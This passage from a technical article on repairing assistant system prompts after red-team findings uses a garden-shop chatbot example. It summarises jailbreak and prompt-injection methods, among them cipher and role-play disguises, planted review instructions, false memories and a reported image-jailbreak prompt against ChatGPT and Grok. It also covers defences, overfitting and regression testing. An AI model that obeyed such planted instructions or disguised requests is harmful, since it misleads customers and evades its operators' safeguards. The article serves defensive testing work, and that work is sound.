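| Hand-written and markers | 26.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 56.4% |

The GEPA instructions were the best defence for GPT-5.4 and the markers were nearly useless, but for Kimi K2.6 it was the other way round. On Gemini, even the hand-written instructions stopped every attack. (The DeepSeek figure for GEPA is 25.2% in the table of results but 21.8% in the text.)

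A separate set of 200 tests used false memories meant to change what the assistant did with its tools. Under the GEPA instructions, the adapted attack succeeded on 1.0% of these tests with GPT-5.4 and 37.5% with Kimi K2.6. The original attack succeeded on 0% and 2.5%, so testing only that attack would have hidden most of the difference between the two models.

The GEPA instructions didn't get these results by blocking all memories, since the assistants still saved them when users asked.

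Mao and colleagues tested transfer more directly by using text they had optimised for Qwen3.5 4B with other models. The text helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model very little, perhaps because the model couldn't follow the guidance reliably. It worked best on another 4-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter model became safer but sometimes completed fewer tasks under attack.

Changing the model can also remove a protection that nobody knew about. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models and found that a low ASR can simply mean a model failed to carry out the disguised request. If the garden shop's current model can't decode a certain cipher, harmful requests in that cipher will fail. A more capable model might decode the cipher and answer, with the same prompt in place.

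Hong and colleagues also found that a defence could turn a safe response into a harmful one. When the shop changes models, it should therefore test the new model with and without the safety text.

### When more rules stop helping

Mu and colleagues found that models struggle with prompts that contain many rules, and SafeEvolve's results may reflect the same problem. On Qwen3 4B, the ASR on AgentDojo rose from 2.03% with the skills alone to 3.40% with the optimised prompt added, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 46% to 39%. Mao and colleagues suggest that the combination can restrict the agent too much.

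*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a system that stores its rules outside the prompt and uses at most two at a time. When an attack succeeds, the system writes a rule about the attack's method, such as hiding a request inside several layers of role-play. For each new message, one model call identifies the method and finds matching rules, a second decides whether to refuse, and a third writes the response.

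Hu and Hooi tested a version that added every stored rule to the prompt, and it often failed to refuse. When they gave the model the relevant rules only as reminders, without the separate decision, it still complied with many attacks. So choosing the right rule helped, but the system also needed a step that enforced it.

The garden shop could apply this idea by adding its pest-control rules only when a customer asks about pests. The software would have to recognise those questions correctly. In SafeEvolve, the harm score rose from 16.80 to 32.03 when the software stopped prioritising the newer skills, so a poor choice of rules can undo much of the benefit.

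### Failures that need another repair

A prompt can tell a model what to do, but it can't give the model an ability it lacks or remove one that the surrounding software provides. The right repair depends on which of these the failure involves:

| Failure at the garden shop | Main repair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses to discuss greenfly | System prompt | The model misunderstood a rule |
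| It applies a 50% discount because a review told it to | Tool permissions | The software lets the model set the price |
| It answers a harmful request hidden in computer code | Classifier on messages or responses | The disguise may work despite the prompt |
| It understands a clear rule but often breaks it | Further training, or another model | The model can't apply the rule reliably |

Suppose the shop tells the assistant to ignore instructions in reviews, and it does so 99% of the time. If 500 customers ask about copper tape, the assistant will follow them about five times, and the chance of no mistakes is less than 1%. A permission can block the discount even when the prompt fails. If the checkout accepts only discounts from the shop's own database, the assistant may still promise 50% off, but it can't apply it.

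SafeEvolve leaves the agent's tools unchanged, so its results show what text and training can do without tighter permissions. On a benchmark not used for optimisation, direct injections succeeded 89% of the time before training and still succeeded 72% of the time afterwards. Permissions can limit the damage from attacks that the model does not detect. For example, an assistant with memory could ask the user for confirmation before saving anything once it has read an outside document, though honest users would also have to answer this extra question.

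Hu and Hooi tested an ordinary safety prompt against CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as encrypted text for the model to decode with a program. On Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate was 57.0% both with and without the prompt. Their full system, which checks each request before answering, reduced it to 1.4%. The prompt did help against some other attacks, and on Llama 3.1 8B it cut the success rate of one from 45.0% to 29.1%.

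This comparison puts prompts at a slight disadvantage, because nobody had optimised the safety prompt for these attacks. Hu and Hooi also sent each type of attack in its own stream, so a rule from an early failure applied to every later request in that stream. Some of their rates are as low as 0.1%, less than one success in their 520 test requests, so the smallest figures call for some caution. But an unchanged rate of 57.0% is good evidence that a general safety instruction can fail to have any effect on a disguised request.

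Pulipaka and colleagues found that a separate model could search documents for planted instructions before the assistant read them. The best scanner scored above 0.96 at locating the attack text. A scanner can make mistakes too, but the assistant doesn't have to watch for attacks while doing its job. This approach needs extra computation. Hu and Hooi's system used about three times as many model calls as a single response and took 43% longer.

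Further training makes sense when the model has clear instructions and still can't follow them. The optimised prompt raised Qwen3 4B's refusal rate on harmful tasks from 7% to 35%. With skills and training, the refusal rate reached 72%, and the score on harmless tasks rose from 44 to 63. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that changing the model may also help when an assistant can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

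But training can do more damage than a bad prompt. Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B with the same rewards but without the optimised text. The share of AgentDojo tasks it completed under attack fell from 60% to 26%, and its harm score rose from 56 to 64. AgentAlign, an existing training method, cut Qwen3 4B's harm score from 35 to 3 but also cut its score on harmless tasks from 44 to 16. Developers who train a model therefore need the same tests for regressions and over-refusal as those who edit a prompt.

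### The case for repairing the prompt first

A prompt is still the sensible place to start for many failures, because the shop can change or restore it in minutes. Mao and colleagues trained one model with 200 updates, each using 256 recorded runs, on four high-end graphics processors. The shop probably couldn't train its rented model.

Written instructions are also easier to check, because a reviewer can read and correct a new rule before release, which nobody can do with DDPO's numbers. If the shop changes providers, it can keep its prompt and retest it on the new model, whereas any training done on the old model would be lost.

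Prompt repair also works well as a temporary measure. The shop could tell the assistant today to ignore offers in reviews, then change the checkout next week so that it rejects false discounts. The shop can then test the assistant without the instruction, and keep the instruction only if it prevents false promises to customers.

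## Overfitting to the attacks already found

A repaired prompt can pass every case that led to the repair and still fail on a new attack. The optimiser can cause this overfitting by writing rules that are too specific. For example, it might respond to the garden shop's cat-poisoning probe by adding "Never help a character in a novel poison a cat". The prompt would then pass that probe, but the rule would cover very little else.

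### New wordings, new families and new tactics

A repair can fail to carry over in three ways, and each needs a different test:

| What changes | Example | Test that detects the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | The customer asks for a film scene instead of a novel | Reworded versions of the repaired probes, which the optimiser hasn't seen |
| The attack family | The customer sends the request in a cipher | Whole families kept out of the optimisation |
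| The attacker's tactics | After a refusal, the customer asks for a scene about rats, then has the animal changed to a cat | A new attack on the repaired system, by testers who see its responses and adjust |

A prompt can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Stored probes can't replace the last test, because they all date from before the repair. In general, tests with adaptive attackers show that a low ASR on a fixed set of attacks overstates a system's safety.

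### Prompts that collect narrow rules

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, measured overfitting in optimised prompts, though on puzzles and arithmetic instead of attacks. If L(p) is the average error of prompt p on a set of cases, they define the generalisation gap as

Δ(p; D′) = L_D′(p) − L_train(p)

where "train" is the set the optimiser worked from and D′ is a set of a different kind. A prompt overfits when optimisation lowers the error on the training set but widens the gap.

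By this definition, a repair can overfit and still help. If the shop's old prompt failed on 70% of the collected attacks and 70% of a new kind, the gap was zero. A new prompt that fails on 10% of the collected attacks and 60% of the new kind has a gap of 50 points, even though it is better on both. The developer therefore needs to check the failure rate on the new kind as well as the gap.

Fu and colleagues blame the gap on prompts that grow longer while their rules get narrower. For a counting task, a broad rule would be to list every item before giving the total. A narrow one would be to count tomatoes as vegetables. They call the average relevance of a rule to the inputs its scope, s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and define a prompt's inefficiency as

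I(p) = length in tokens × (1 − average s)

A 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 scores 10. If an optimiser adds 250 tokens of special cases and the average scope falls to 0.4, the score rises to 210.

Nobody can calculate scope exactly, so TextReg doesn't minimise this number directly. It changes the usual procedure in three places:

1. Before an edit, a language model sorts the proposed corrections into general rules, patches for single cases and matters of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also keeps a record of earlier rules and gives more weight to those that keep coming up.
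2. After the edit, the software checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a model judges whether its rules have become narrower. If either has happened, a model writes advice on shortening or generalising the prompt.
3. The next rewrite makes the necessary corrections first and follows this advice where it can.

The researchers optimised prompts on two kinds of puzzle with three objects: working out an order from clues, and tracking objects as people swap them. They then tested the prompts on the same puzzles with five and seven objects, using four small open models. These are their accuracy figures, averaged over the models, with a fixed "think step by step" prompt for comparison:

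| Puzzle | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, five objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 56.9% |
| Order, seven objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 51.5% |
| Swaps, five objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 68.4% |
| Swaps, seven objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 64.1% |

On the ordering puzzles, prompts optimised with TextGrad did worse than the fixed prompt. On the seven-object puzzles, with two of the models, TextGrad's prompt grew from 41 to 351 tokens over 12 steps while its accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompt reached 160 tokens and 47.0% accuracy.

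The largest gain over TextGrad that Fu and colleagues report is 11.8 points, for one model on the five-object ordering puzzles. TextReg scored 57.9% there and the fixed prompt scored 57.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from avoiding the drop that TextGrad caused. On the swapping puzzles, TextReg improved on the fixed prompt by about 12 points on average.

Length doesn't explain everything. REVOLVE, another optimiser in the comparison, produced prompts of only 131 tokens but reached 43.9% where TextReg reached 47.0%.

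On new three-object puzzles, TextReg scored about two points lower than TextGrad on average. A developer who tested only on familiar kinds of puzzles would have chosen TextGrad, even though its prompts did worse on the harder puzzles.

None of these tests involved safety, where scope needs care. Very few of the garden shop's customers want to poison anything, so even a good rule against it has a low scope if the developer counts all questions. TextReg also treats a correction for a rare situation as a likely patch, and might discard one that prevents a serious harm. A safety rule's scope is better measured as the share of attacks it covers.

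### What theory can guarantee from a small sample

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, are more optimistic. They use a type of result called a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits how far the true error can exceed the error on the examples. For a single prompt p and m examples, a standard version is

true error ≤ training error + √([−ln P(p) + ln(m/δ)] / 2m)

P(p) is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text, and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. An optimiser that can choose any text may find a prompt that fits the examples by luck. Restricting it to prompts with high P(p) leaves far fewer options, so a good score is less likely to be luck.

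The probability depends on what the language model reads first. Madras and colleagues improved the bound by first telling it that the next text would be a prompt for detecting hate speech. They then had the optimiser minimise the bound instead of the training error, using 150 to 300 labelled comments:

| Prompt | Training error | Test error | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
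| A 30-word definition, optimised for accuracy alone | 8.7% | 14.1% | Over 100% |

The long prompt did better on the training examples and worse on the test, as one would expect from overfitting. But the confidence intervals of the test errors overlap, so the difference on the test could be chance. The researchers acknowledge that a bound of 46.8% is far too loose for a release decision. They achieved a bound below 100% from very few examples.

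The guarantee rests on three assumptions, and red-team data can meet only the first two. First, the error on each case must have a limited range, which is true of a pass-or-fail label. Second, the developer must not use the cases that measure the training error to choose the text that the language model reads first. This is easy to arrange. Third, the cases must be independent draws from the inputs that the prompt will face later. The shop's failures aren't, because a scanner generated them, many are variants of each other, and the shop kept them because the old prompt failed on them. Even a random sample of a scanner's output would support a guarantee only for more output from that scanner.

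Longer prompts also get weaker guarantees, because the language model gives them lower probabilities. It gave "Is this hate speech?" a probability of about 1 in 37 million and the 30-word prompt about 1 in 10³⁶. If a 300-word page of safety rules were as predictable per word as the 30-word prompt, the shop would need about 42,000 cases to bring the square-root term down to 10 points (with δ = 0.1). With 60 cases, the term would be over 100 points, so the rules might still work on new attacks, but this theory couldn't guarantee it.

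Madras and colleagues deal with new cases from the same source, while Fu and colleagues test on harder cases of a different size, so the two papers don't really contradict each other. Both give reason to prefer short, ordinary instructions to a long list of exceptions.

### How a test set wears out

Held-out cases give a fair result the first time, but each later use makes them less reliable. Suppose the shop's prompt has a true ASR of 8%, and the release gate allows at most four failures on 100 held-out probes. The prompt has a 9% chance of passing by luck. If the shop rewords it ten times and the true ASR stays at 8%, the chance that at least one version passes is 61%, assuming the results are independent.

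Overfitting can be worse when each prompt edit depends on the last result. *Adaptive data analysis* is the study of this situation, in which earlier answers from a dataset determine the next question.

If the shop writes 20 prompts before testing any of them, only those 20 can ever meet the test set. But if it writes each prompt after learning whether the previous one passed, there are two possible second prompts, four possible third prompts, and so on. After k rounds, the number of prompts that the shop could have tested, M, is 2ᵏ − 1. For 20 rounds, that is over a million, and the test set has to be representative for all of them. With n independent cases, all M scores will be within

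ε = √(ln(40M) / 2n)

of their true values with at least 95% confidence. For 100 cases, this gives:

| Prompts tested | All written in advance | Each written after the last result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 points | 14 points |
| 20 | 18 points | 30 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 60 points |

These are worst-case limits, and an ordinary developer will usually do much better. But the calculation assumes that the shop learns only "pass" or "fail". If it sees the exact score or reads the failed probes, it can react in many more ways and M grows faster. So the person who runs the final test should report only "pass" or "fail", and the person who edits the prompt shouldn't see the test cases.

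*GAAPO* (Sécheresse, Guilbert-Ly and Villedieu de Torcy, 2025) provides a real example of overfitting. Its optimiser creates new prompts from the best earlier ones, and it used the same 50 examples to choose the best prompts in every generation. On a task of labelling types of hate speech, the top prompt scored 60% on those 50 examples but 46% on 200 examples not used for selection. Scores fell by 14 points for Pryzant and colleagues' method and 18 points for random rewording, but by only two for OPRO, which had the lowest scores.

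With another model, Sécheresse and colleagues compared two settings that used the same number of model calls and tested about 500 prompts each. The gap was 8 points with 20 prompts per generation for 25 generations, and 22 points with 50 prompts per generation for ten generations. (The paper swaps the labels of the two sets in places, but the higher scores seem to belong to the set used for selection.) The number of prompts tested doesn't explain the difference, but some of it may be chance, because the scores come from only 50 examples.

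A team can keep a held-out set reliable for longer by deciding in advance how often to use it, for instance once per release. Once the team has read the failures or used them to edit the prompt, it should move those cases to the optimisation or regression set and collect new ones for the next final test.

### Leaving out one attack family at a time

A developer with only a few attack families may not want to reserve any of them permanently for testing. They can instead run the optimiser several times, leaving out a different family each time and testing the resulting prompt on that family.

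In this invented example, the shop has five families of 20 cases. The numbers are failures out of 20, and bold marks the family that the optimiser didn't see:

| Family left out | Novel | Cipher | Planted text | Slow build-up | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original prompt) | 14 | 16 | 12 | 15 | 13 |
| Novel | **13** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Cipher | 2 | **16** | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Planted text | 2 | 3 | **11** | 5 | 2 |
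| Slow build-up | 1 | 3 | 2 | **14** | 2 |
| False authority | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | **12** |

The original prompt fails on 70 of the 100 cases. The repaired prompts fail on 13% of the cases from families the optimiser saw, but on 66 of the 100 from families it didn't see. The optimiser has learned to stop these five kinds of attack but almost nothing about harmful requests in general. A random split of the 100 cases would probably have hidden this.

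The figures outside the diagonal come from cases the optimiser worked on, so they are too favourable even for those families. To test new wordings as well, the shop could hold out five cases from each family in every run.

Good results on the diagonal would also need caution, because five families are a small sample of the ways to attack an assistant, however many cases each contains. Even if the repair worked on all five left-out families, and they were a random sample, the formula for zero failures would give an upper bound of 45% on the share of families where the repair doesn't work. A drop on the diagonal could also mean that the assistant is refusing more requests of every kind, so each run should include the harmless look-alikes.

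This method tests the optimisation procedure instead of one finished prompt. The shop would normally run the optimiser once more on all five families and release the resulting prompt, leaving no stored family to test it on.

### Rapid response and what followed

*Rapid Response* (2024) proposed repairing systems quickly after seeing a few examples of an attack. It repaired a guard, a separate model that screens for attacks, by training it further. On the study's own benchmark, this substantially reduced the success of attacks similar to the examples and of new kinds of attack, and the system refused only modestly more harmless requests. The researchers generated many similar attacks from the few examples, a step they call proliferation, and found this step important for generalising to new attacks.

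*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled data and tracked its performance over the next nine months. The detector got worse as attacks changed, although its error rates stayed fairly low. Regular retraining let it keep up.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated a guard as new attacks arrived. The guard took two updates to reach its best result against attacks with a fixed script. It took longer with requests in Base64 (a way of encoding text) or Zulu, and its success rate against them often levelled off at a lower point. It forgot little of what it had learned before.

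A release test can also understate how much quick repairs help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer who patches weaknesses every 24 hours. A real attacker may get only a few answers from a successful method before the patch arrives, because the rest of the attacker's work takes time, but a tester with a prepared list of requests could submit them all in one day. The safety case therefore suggests testing the patching separately, with extra scenarios where testers have found a way in.

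All of this concerns repairs by training, but *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines prompts that people repaired by hand. It analyses 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions for a model that guards a virtual bank account, and try to talk other players' models into opening the accounts they guard. Players can read every attack on their own account.

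When the owner returned within a week of a successful attack, the defence changed in 78% of cases. Afterwards, the success rate of attacks from the same family fell by 24.5 points against that player relative to other defenders. But Chen and colleagues grouped attacks by how much of their text matched, so a "family" is mostly a set of rewordings. The result suggests that defences improved against new wordings, but it doesn't show whether they improved against attacks that exploit a different weakness. The study is observational, and the models date from 2023.

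Even a narrow repair can be useful, because people reuse successful attacks. Of the attacks that had broken their own defence, players used 10.0% against somebody else within a week. They used 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating but hadn't reached them.

### The image prompt of June 2026

In June 2026 the BBC reported on a prompt that made ChatGPT produce sexualised and very violent images. According to the news site Nairametrics, which summarised the report, the prompt was a slightly altered version of a popular one meant to give funny results, and it didn't ask for any particular subject. Mindgard, a British AI security firm, had reported it to OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. A first attempt to block the prompt was easy to get around.

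OpenAI added more safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but the researchers said that prompts with further small changes still got past them. They said they had also found an alternative to an earlier method for making nude deepfakes after OpenAI said it had fixed that weakness.

If the researchers are right, the repair failed against new wordings, the easiest level. OpenAI's statement mentions safeguards against "this type of prompt" but doesn't explain how they work, so we can't count this case as a failed system prompt change. Nairametrics gives no success rates, so the new safeguards might have stopped most variants or hardly any.

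Such rates matter because a developer who tries a repaired case only once or twice could easily conclude that it is fixed. A July follow-up, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), reports Mindgard's claim that the prompt also worked on Grok. When Axios tried it, Grok repeatedly refused, and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts could be true if the prompt works only occasionally.

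### Reducing overfitting

The most direct remedy is to write fresh probes after every repair. Some should be rewordings of the repaired case, which a language model can produce in bulk, as in *Rapid Response*. Others should come from people or programs that attack the new prompt and can see its responses. The shop should run all of them several times before showing any to the optimiser.

Limiting the prompt's length also helps a little. When Fu and colleagues added a penalty for long prompts to TextGrad, average accuracy on the larger puzzles rose by about 2 points, compared with 7 for TextReg. With a fixed limit, the optimiser can add a rule only by shortening, merging or removing something else. The developer should exempt rules against rare but serious harms.

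Writing rules as general principles addresses their narrowness more directly. The shop could replace its rules about novels, films and ciphers with one principle: "Judge a request by what your answer would let someone do, whatever story or format it comes in. Don't give anyone a way to harm a person, pet or wild animal." SafeEvolve's three general rules did about as well against planted instructions as its full set of skills.

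A principle can be too broad, though. Slugs and greenfly are also wild animals, so this one could bring back refusals that the shop has already fixed. It needs an exception for garden pests, and testing it on the harmless look-alikes will show whether the exception works. The shop can then delete the narrow rules and repeat the leave-one-family-out test. If failures in the left-out families stay low, the shop can leave the narrow rules out of the prompt.

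## Finding new failures before release

Deleting a narrow rule can break cases that used to pass, just as adding one can, and an average score may not show it. Suppose the garden shop tests two edits on the same 400 cases. Edit A fixes two cases and breaks none, while Edit B fixes ten and breaks eight. Both raise the score by half a percentage point, but with Edit B, eight cases that used to pass now fail, and one of them could be the cat-poisoning probe.

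Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, separate the two kinds of change. A recovery is a case that failed under the old prompt and passes under the new one, and a regression is the reverse. If R is the number of recoveries and G the number of regressions, then

net change N = R − G

churn C = R + G

A net change of N across n cases changes the score by N/n. Both edits have a net change of 2, but churn is 2 for Edit A and 18 for Edit B. Any churn beyond the net change consists of recoveries and regressions that cancel out in the average.

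### Regressions behind a better score

The idea is older than prompt optimisers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, credit Yan and colleagues with applying it to image classifiers in 2021. Yan and colleagues distinguished lowering a new model's overall error from avoiding "negative flips", which are images that the old model classifies correctly but the new one gets wrong.

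Ma and colleagues found many such flips in language models. They took five versions of GPT-3.5, treated each of the ten possible pairs as an update, and used four prompts to sort online comments and GitHub discussions into toxic and non-toxic. Overall, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. When an update improved a prompt's accuracy, it still broke at least one correct prediction 87.9% of the time.

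Most of these regressions weren't borderline cases. Ma and colleagues ran each text 20 times, and 63.8% of the regressions involved texts on which the model gave the same answer every time. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the GitHub set but 90% of its regressions, so the updates mainly made the filter worse at catching toxic discussions.

Ma and colleagues recommend setting thresholds for groups of similar cases, such as political insults, rather than treating each prediction as a test, because single predictions change so often. The garden shop could do this for each attack family and each kind of harmless question. It would still need individual tests for the few cases where one wrong answer could injure someone.

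### An optimiser that sees what it broke

Mitra and Mahmud built RFDPO, an optimiser in which GPT-5 rewrites the prompt for a smaller model in at most three rounds. From the second round on, GPT-5 receives every case that the last edit fixed or broke, along with the earlier text of the sections that edit changed. RFDPO has no regression gate, so each edit becomes the starting point for the next even if it lowered the score. At the end, RFDPO usually returns the version with the best score on the selection set.

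The researchers tested it on five benchmarks with two models. These are the results on held-out cases:

| Benchmark | Model | Cases | Recoveries | Regressions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −3.3 |
| PUPA (removing private details) | GPT-4o mini | 38 | 7 | 3 | +10.5 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +26.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | GPT-4o mini | 42 | 6 | 4 | +4.8 |
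| IFBench | GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +23.8 |
| Hearsay (a rule of US evidence law) | GPT-4o mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −2.0 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +2.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions, six subjects) | GPT-4o mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +2.0 |
| MMLU | GPT-4.1 mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | +2.3 |

In five of the nine rows, churn was at least five times the net change. On the hearsay questions, GPT-4o mini's score fell by only one case, but 17 of its 49 results changed.

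The runs that returned an edited prompt gained an average of 7.9 points on the selection set and 5.2 on the held-out cases. Some gap is normal, since the optimiser had seen the selection cases. In a separate check with an earlier version of the optimiser, letting it see the test cases raised the test score from 73.4% to 95.3%.

None of the five benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so these results don't show how many cases a safety repair would break. The test sets are also small, and Mitra and Mahmud ran each configuration only once.

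In a small experiment on the hearsay questions, telling the optimiser about its regressions made its edits less disruptive but no more accurate. An average of 3.1 training cases changed per round with this information and 5.2 without it. Accuracy on the held-out cases fell by more than five points either way. *HERO* (2026), which optimises prompts for writing programs, found a modest benefit from showing the optimiser successes as well as failures. The average number of fixes per break was 2.23 with both and 1.91 with failures alone.

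### Could the difference be chance?

The exact McNemar test treats each changed case as a coin flip, like the earlier calculation for Arize's eight improvements. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the edit makes no real difference. As *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains, the test ignores cases with the same result under both versions. If k is the smaller of R and G, then

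p = 2 × [(C choose 0) + (C choose 1) + … + (C choose k)] / 2ᶜ

where "C choose j" is the number of ways to pick j cases out of C, and any result above 1 counts as 1. On IFBench, GPT-4.1 mini had 12 recoveries and 2 regressions, so

p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 16,384 = 0.013

Chance would rarely produce such a split. On PUPA, GPT-4o mini had 7 recoveries and 3 regressions:

p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 1,024 = 0.34

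An edit with no real effect would produce a split as uneven as the one behind the 10.5-point gain about a third of the time. Of the nine rows, only the two with gains above 20 points have p-values below 0.05. A developer needs at least six changed cases, all in the same direction, to get below that threshold.

A high p doesn't show that an edit is harmless. Edit B's ten recoveries and eight regressions give a p of 0.81, but the eight cases are still broken. To decide whether to release a prompt, the shop needs to know how large a loss the results leave open. An approximate 95% interval for the change in score is

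N/n ± 1.96 × √(C − N²/n) / n

For Edit A the interval runs from −0.2 to +1.2 points, and for Edit B from −1.6 to +2.6, though the approximation is rough when only a few cases change. Both edits have the same gain, but Edit B's higher churn makes its true effect less certain. If the shop is willing to risk a loss of up to one point, Edit A passes and Edit B fails. Statisticians call this limit a non-inferiority margin. Han and Kim also set theirs at one point, and one of their prompts failed despite a gain of 1.7 points because its interval extended to a loss of 1.3.

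A small margin requires many cases. If the old and new prompts are equally good and 6% of results change between them, the shop would need about 1,200 cases for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than two points. If only 2% of results change, about 400 are enough. These figures assume a paired test, which runs both prompts on the same cases and so needs fewer of them. In 40 comparisons between models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many cases as an unpaired one.

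### Repeated runs

Results can change between runs of the same prompt. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on 42 IFBench cases at temperature zero, one result changed. Han and Kim ran their original prompt twice and found new violations of each requirement in at most 0.7% of cases.

Results can vary much more between runs for agents that carry out long tasks. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that rewrite the prompts, tools and workflow of agents that fix software bugs. Half of the changes in validation task results disappeared on a rerun. Counting only the changes that held, the edits fixed 148 tasks and broke 134.

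Even a fairly reliable assistant can appear to regress on many cases when a prompt edit has no effect. If a case passes with probability s under both the old and new prompts, running it once under each will show a regression with probability s(1 − s), and a recovery with the same probability. With 200 cases that each pass 95% of the time, the shop should expect about nine or ten apparent regressions and as many recoveries.

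Running every case five times under each prompt makes real changes easier to see. A drop from five passes to none is very unlikely to be chance, but a drop from five to four means little. The shop should calculate one pass rate per case under each prompt and compare those rates, because five runs of one question provide less information than five different questions. It should also treat recoveries and regressions alike, because rerunning only the regressions and crossing off those that disappear makes the new prompt look better than it is.

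Wang and colleagues' method counts a task as fixed only after it passes twice. That is sensible for repairs, but for severe failures the shop should count every failure, since an attacker can keep trying. A majority vote over five runs would pass a probe that produced poisoning instructions in two of them. Rare failures also take many runs to find. If a probe succeeds 10% of the time, the shop needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

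The choice of cases matters as much as the number of runs. One of Wang and colleagues' optimisers tested its draft edits only on tasks that were already failing, which could not regress. Optimisers that could revise their own working methods included a passing task in 34 of 81 trials, compared with 2 of 89 for those that couldn't.

### Requirements outside the score

A regression can also go unnoticed because nobody measures the behaviour that broke. Han and Kim gave three optimisers, GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, a prompt that asked for correct answers. The prompt also required the model to return only a JSON object (structured text that a program can read), cite its sources by title, keep the answer to 20 words, and say when the text didn't contain an answer. The optimisers' score counted only correct answers.

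On HotpotQA, the share of correct answers rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, depending on the optimiser, but invalid or missing citations rose by 11 to 42 points. The optimised prompts had made the model write out its reasoning before the JSON object. Because responses were limited to 200 tokens, between 14% and 47% of them ended before the answer began. Under Han and Kim's rules, each of these counted as a failure on every applicable requirement.

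With the limit raised to 1,024 tokens, every response reached its answer. Accuracy rose further, and there were about as many citation, length and abstention failures as with the original prompt, or fewer. Hundreds of apparent regressions therefore came from the token limit, which the developer could raise without editing the prompt. But the responses still broke the rule about returning only JSON, so a strict program would have rejected many of them.

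This analysis came after the planned tests and covers only one model, but it suggests an easy check. The garden shop should test each prompt with its live assistant's length limit, count the responses that are cut off, and group regressions by cause before deciding how serious they are.

### When every case must pass

The shop's first release gate required every case in the regression set to pass. Suppose the set has 200 independent cases and each passes 99.5% of the time. The chance that all of them pass together is

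0.995²⁰⁰ = 37%

The gate would therefore reject this prompt nearly two-thirds of the time. It would reject the prompt already in use just as often if that prompt were equally reliable. To have a 95% chance of a run with no failures, a prompt could fail each case only about once in 3,900 attempts.

Han and Kim saw this happen with a slightly looser rule, which allowed no net regression on any requirement. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimised candidates, so the entire gain in accuracy was lost. Many of those candidates did have the problem with cut-off responses. But in three runs the rule also rejected the original prompt when it was compared with itself, because one or two results had changed by chance.

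Ordinary software has the same problem with flaky tests, which pass or fail at random. According to *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026), Google reported that flaky tests caused 3.5% of its automated test runs to fail. A developer who knows that a gate is unreliable may run it again. The shop's prompt has a 37% chance of passing each time, so it would pass at least once in five attempts about 90% of the time, as would any other prompt with the same failure rate, however serious its failures.

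### A gate with separate rules

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for new versions of a company's internal marketing assistant. Each version must complete at least 80% of tasks, keep track of the conversation in 90% of research tasks, pass 95% of safety tests, and cite evidence in 80% of the answers that need it. At least 95% of responses must arrive within 15 seconds. A version that meets every threshold goes ahead, a near miss waits for human review, and a version that scores below 70% of any threshold is rejected immediately. In 38 test runs, the gate rejected two versions, and it would have missed both without the evidence requirement.

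With separate thresholds, fast responses can't make up for unsafe ones. But the assistant completed 92% to 95% of tasks before the study, so a new version could lose 12 percentage points and still pass. The safety threshold also weights all safety tests equally, so a version could fail the most dangerous 5% and still pass.

Zhou recommends a separate set of tests for each type of risk. The garden shop could combine this with comparisons between the old and new prompts. The numbers here are only examples:

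| Group | Test | Rule for the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases, such as instructions for poisoning an animal | 40 cases, ten runs each | No confirmed failures, with one retest as described below |
| Ordinary cases, such as false discounts | 200 held-out probes | ASR under 5%, more recoveries than regressions, and a person reads every regression |
| Harmless requests | 400 questions that resemble attacks | Over-refusal under 5%, and an interval that rules out a rise of more than two points |
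| Task quality | 400 typical customer questions | An interval that rules out a loss of more than two points, and under 1% of responses cut off |
| Cost | The same 400 questions | Average cost per response up by no more than 10% |

The shop should also compare the new prompt with the original on the harmless requests and task quality, so that small losses don't add up as they can under SafeEvolve's acceptance rule. The held-out probes need to include whole attack families that the optimiser hasn't seen.

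Each rule adds another chance of rejecting a good prompt. If a good prompt has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent rules, it has only a 77% chance of passing all five. The team can reduce this problem by using more cases or wider margins, but it should set the number of cases and the margins before it sees the results, because a margin chosen afterwards tends to be just wide enough to pass the prompt the team already wants to release.

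### Severe cases and bad luck

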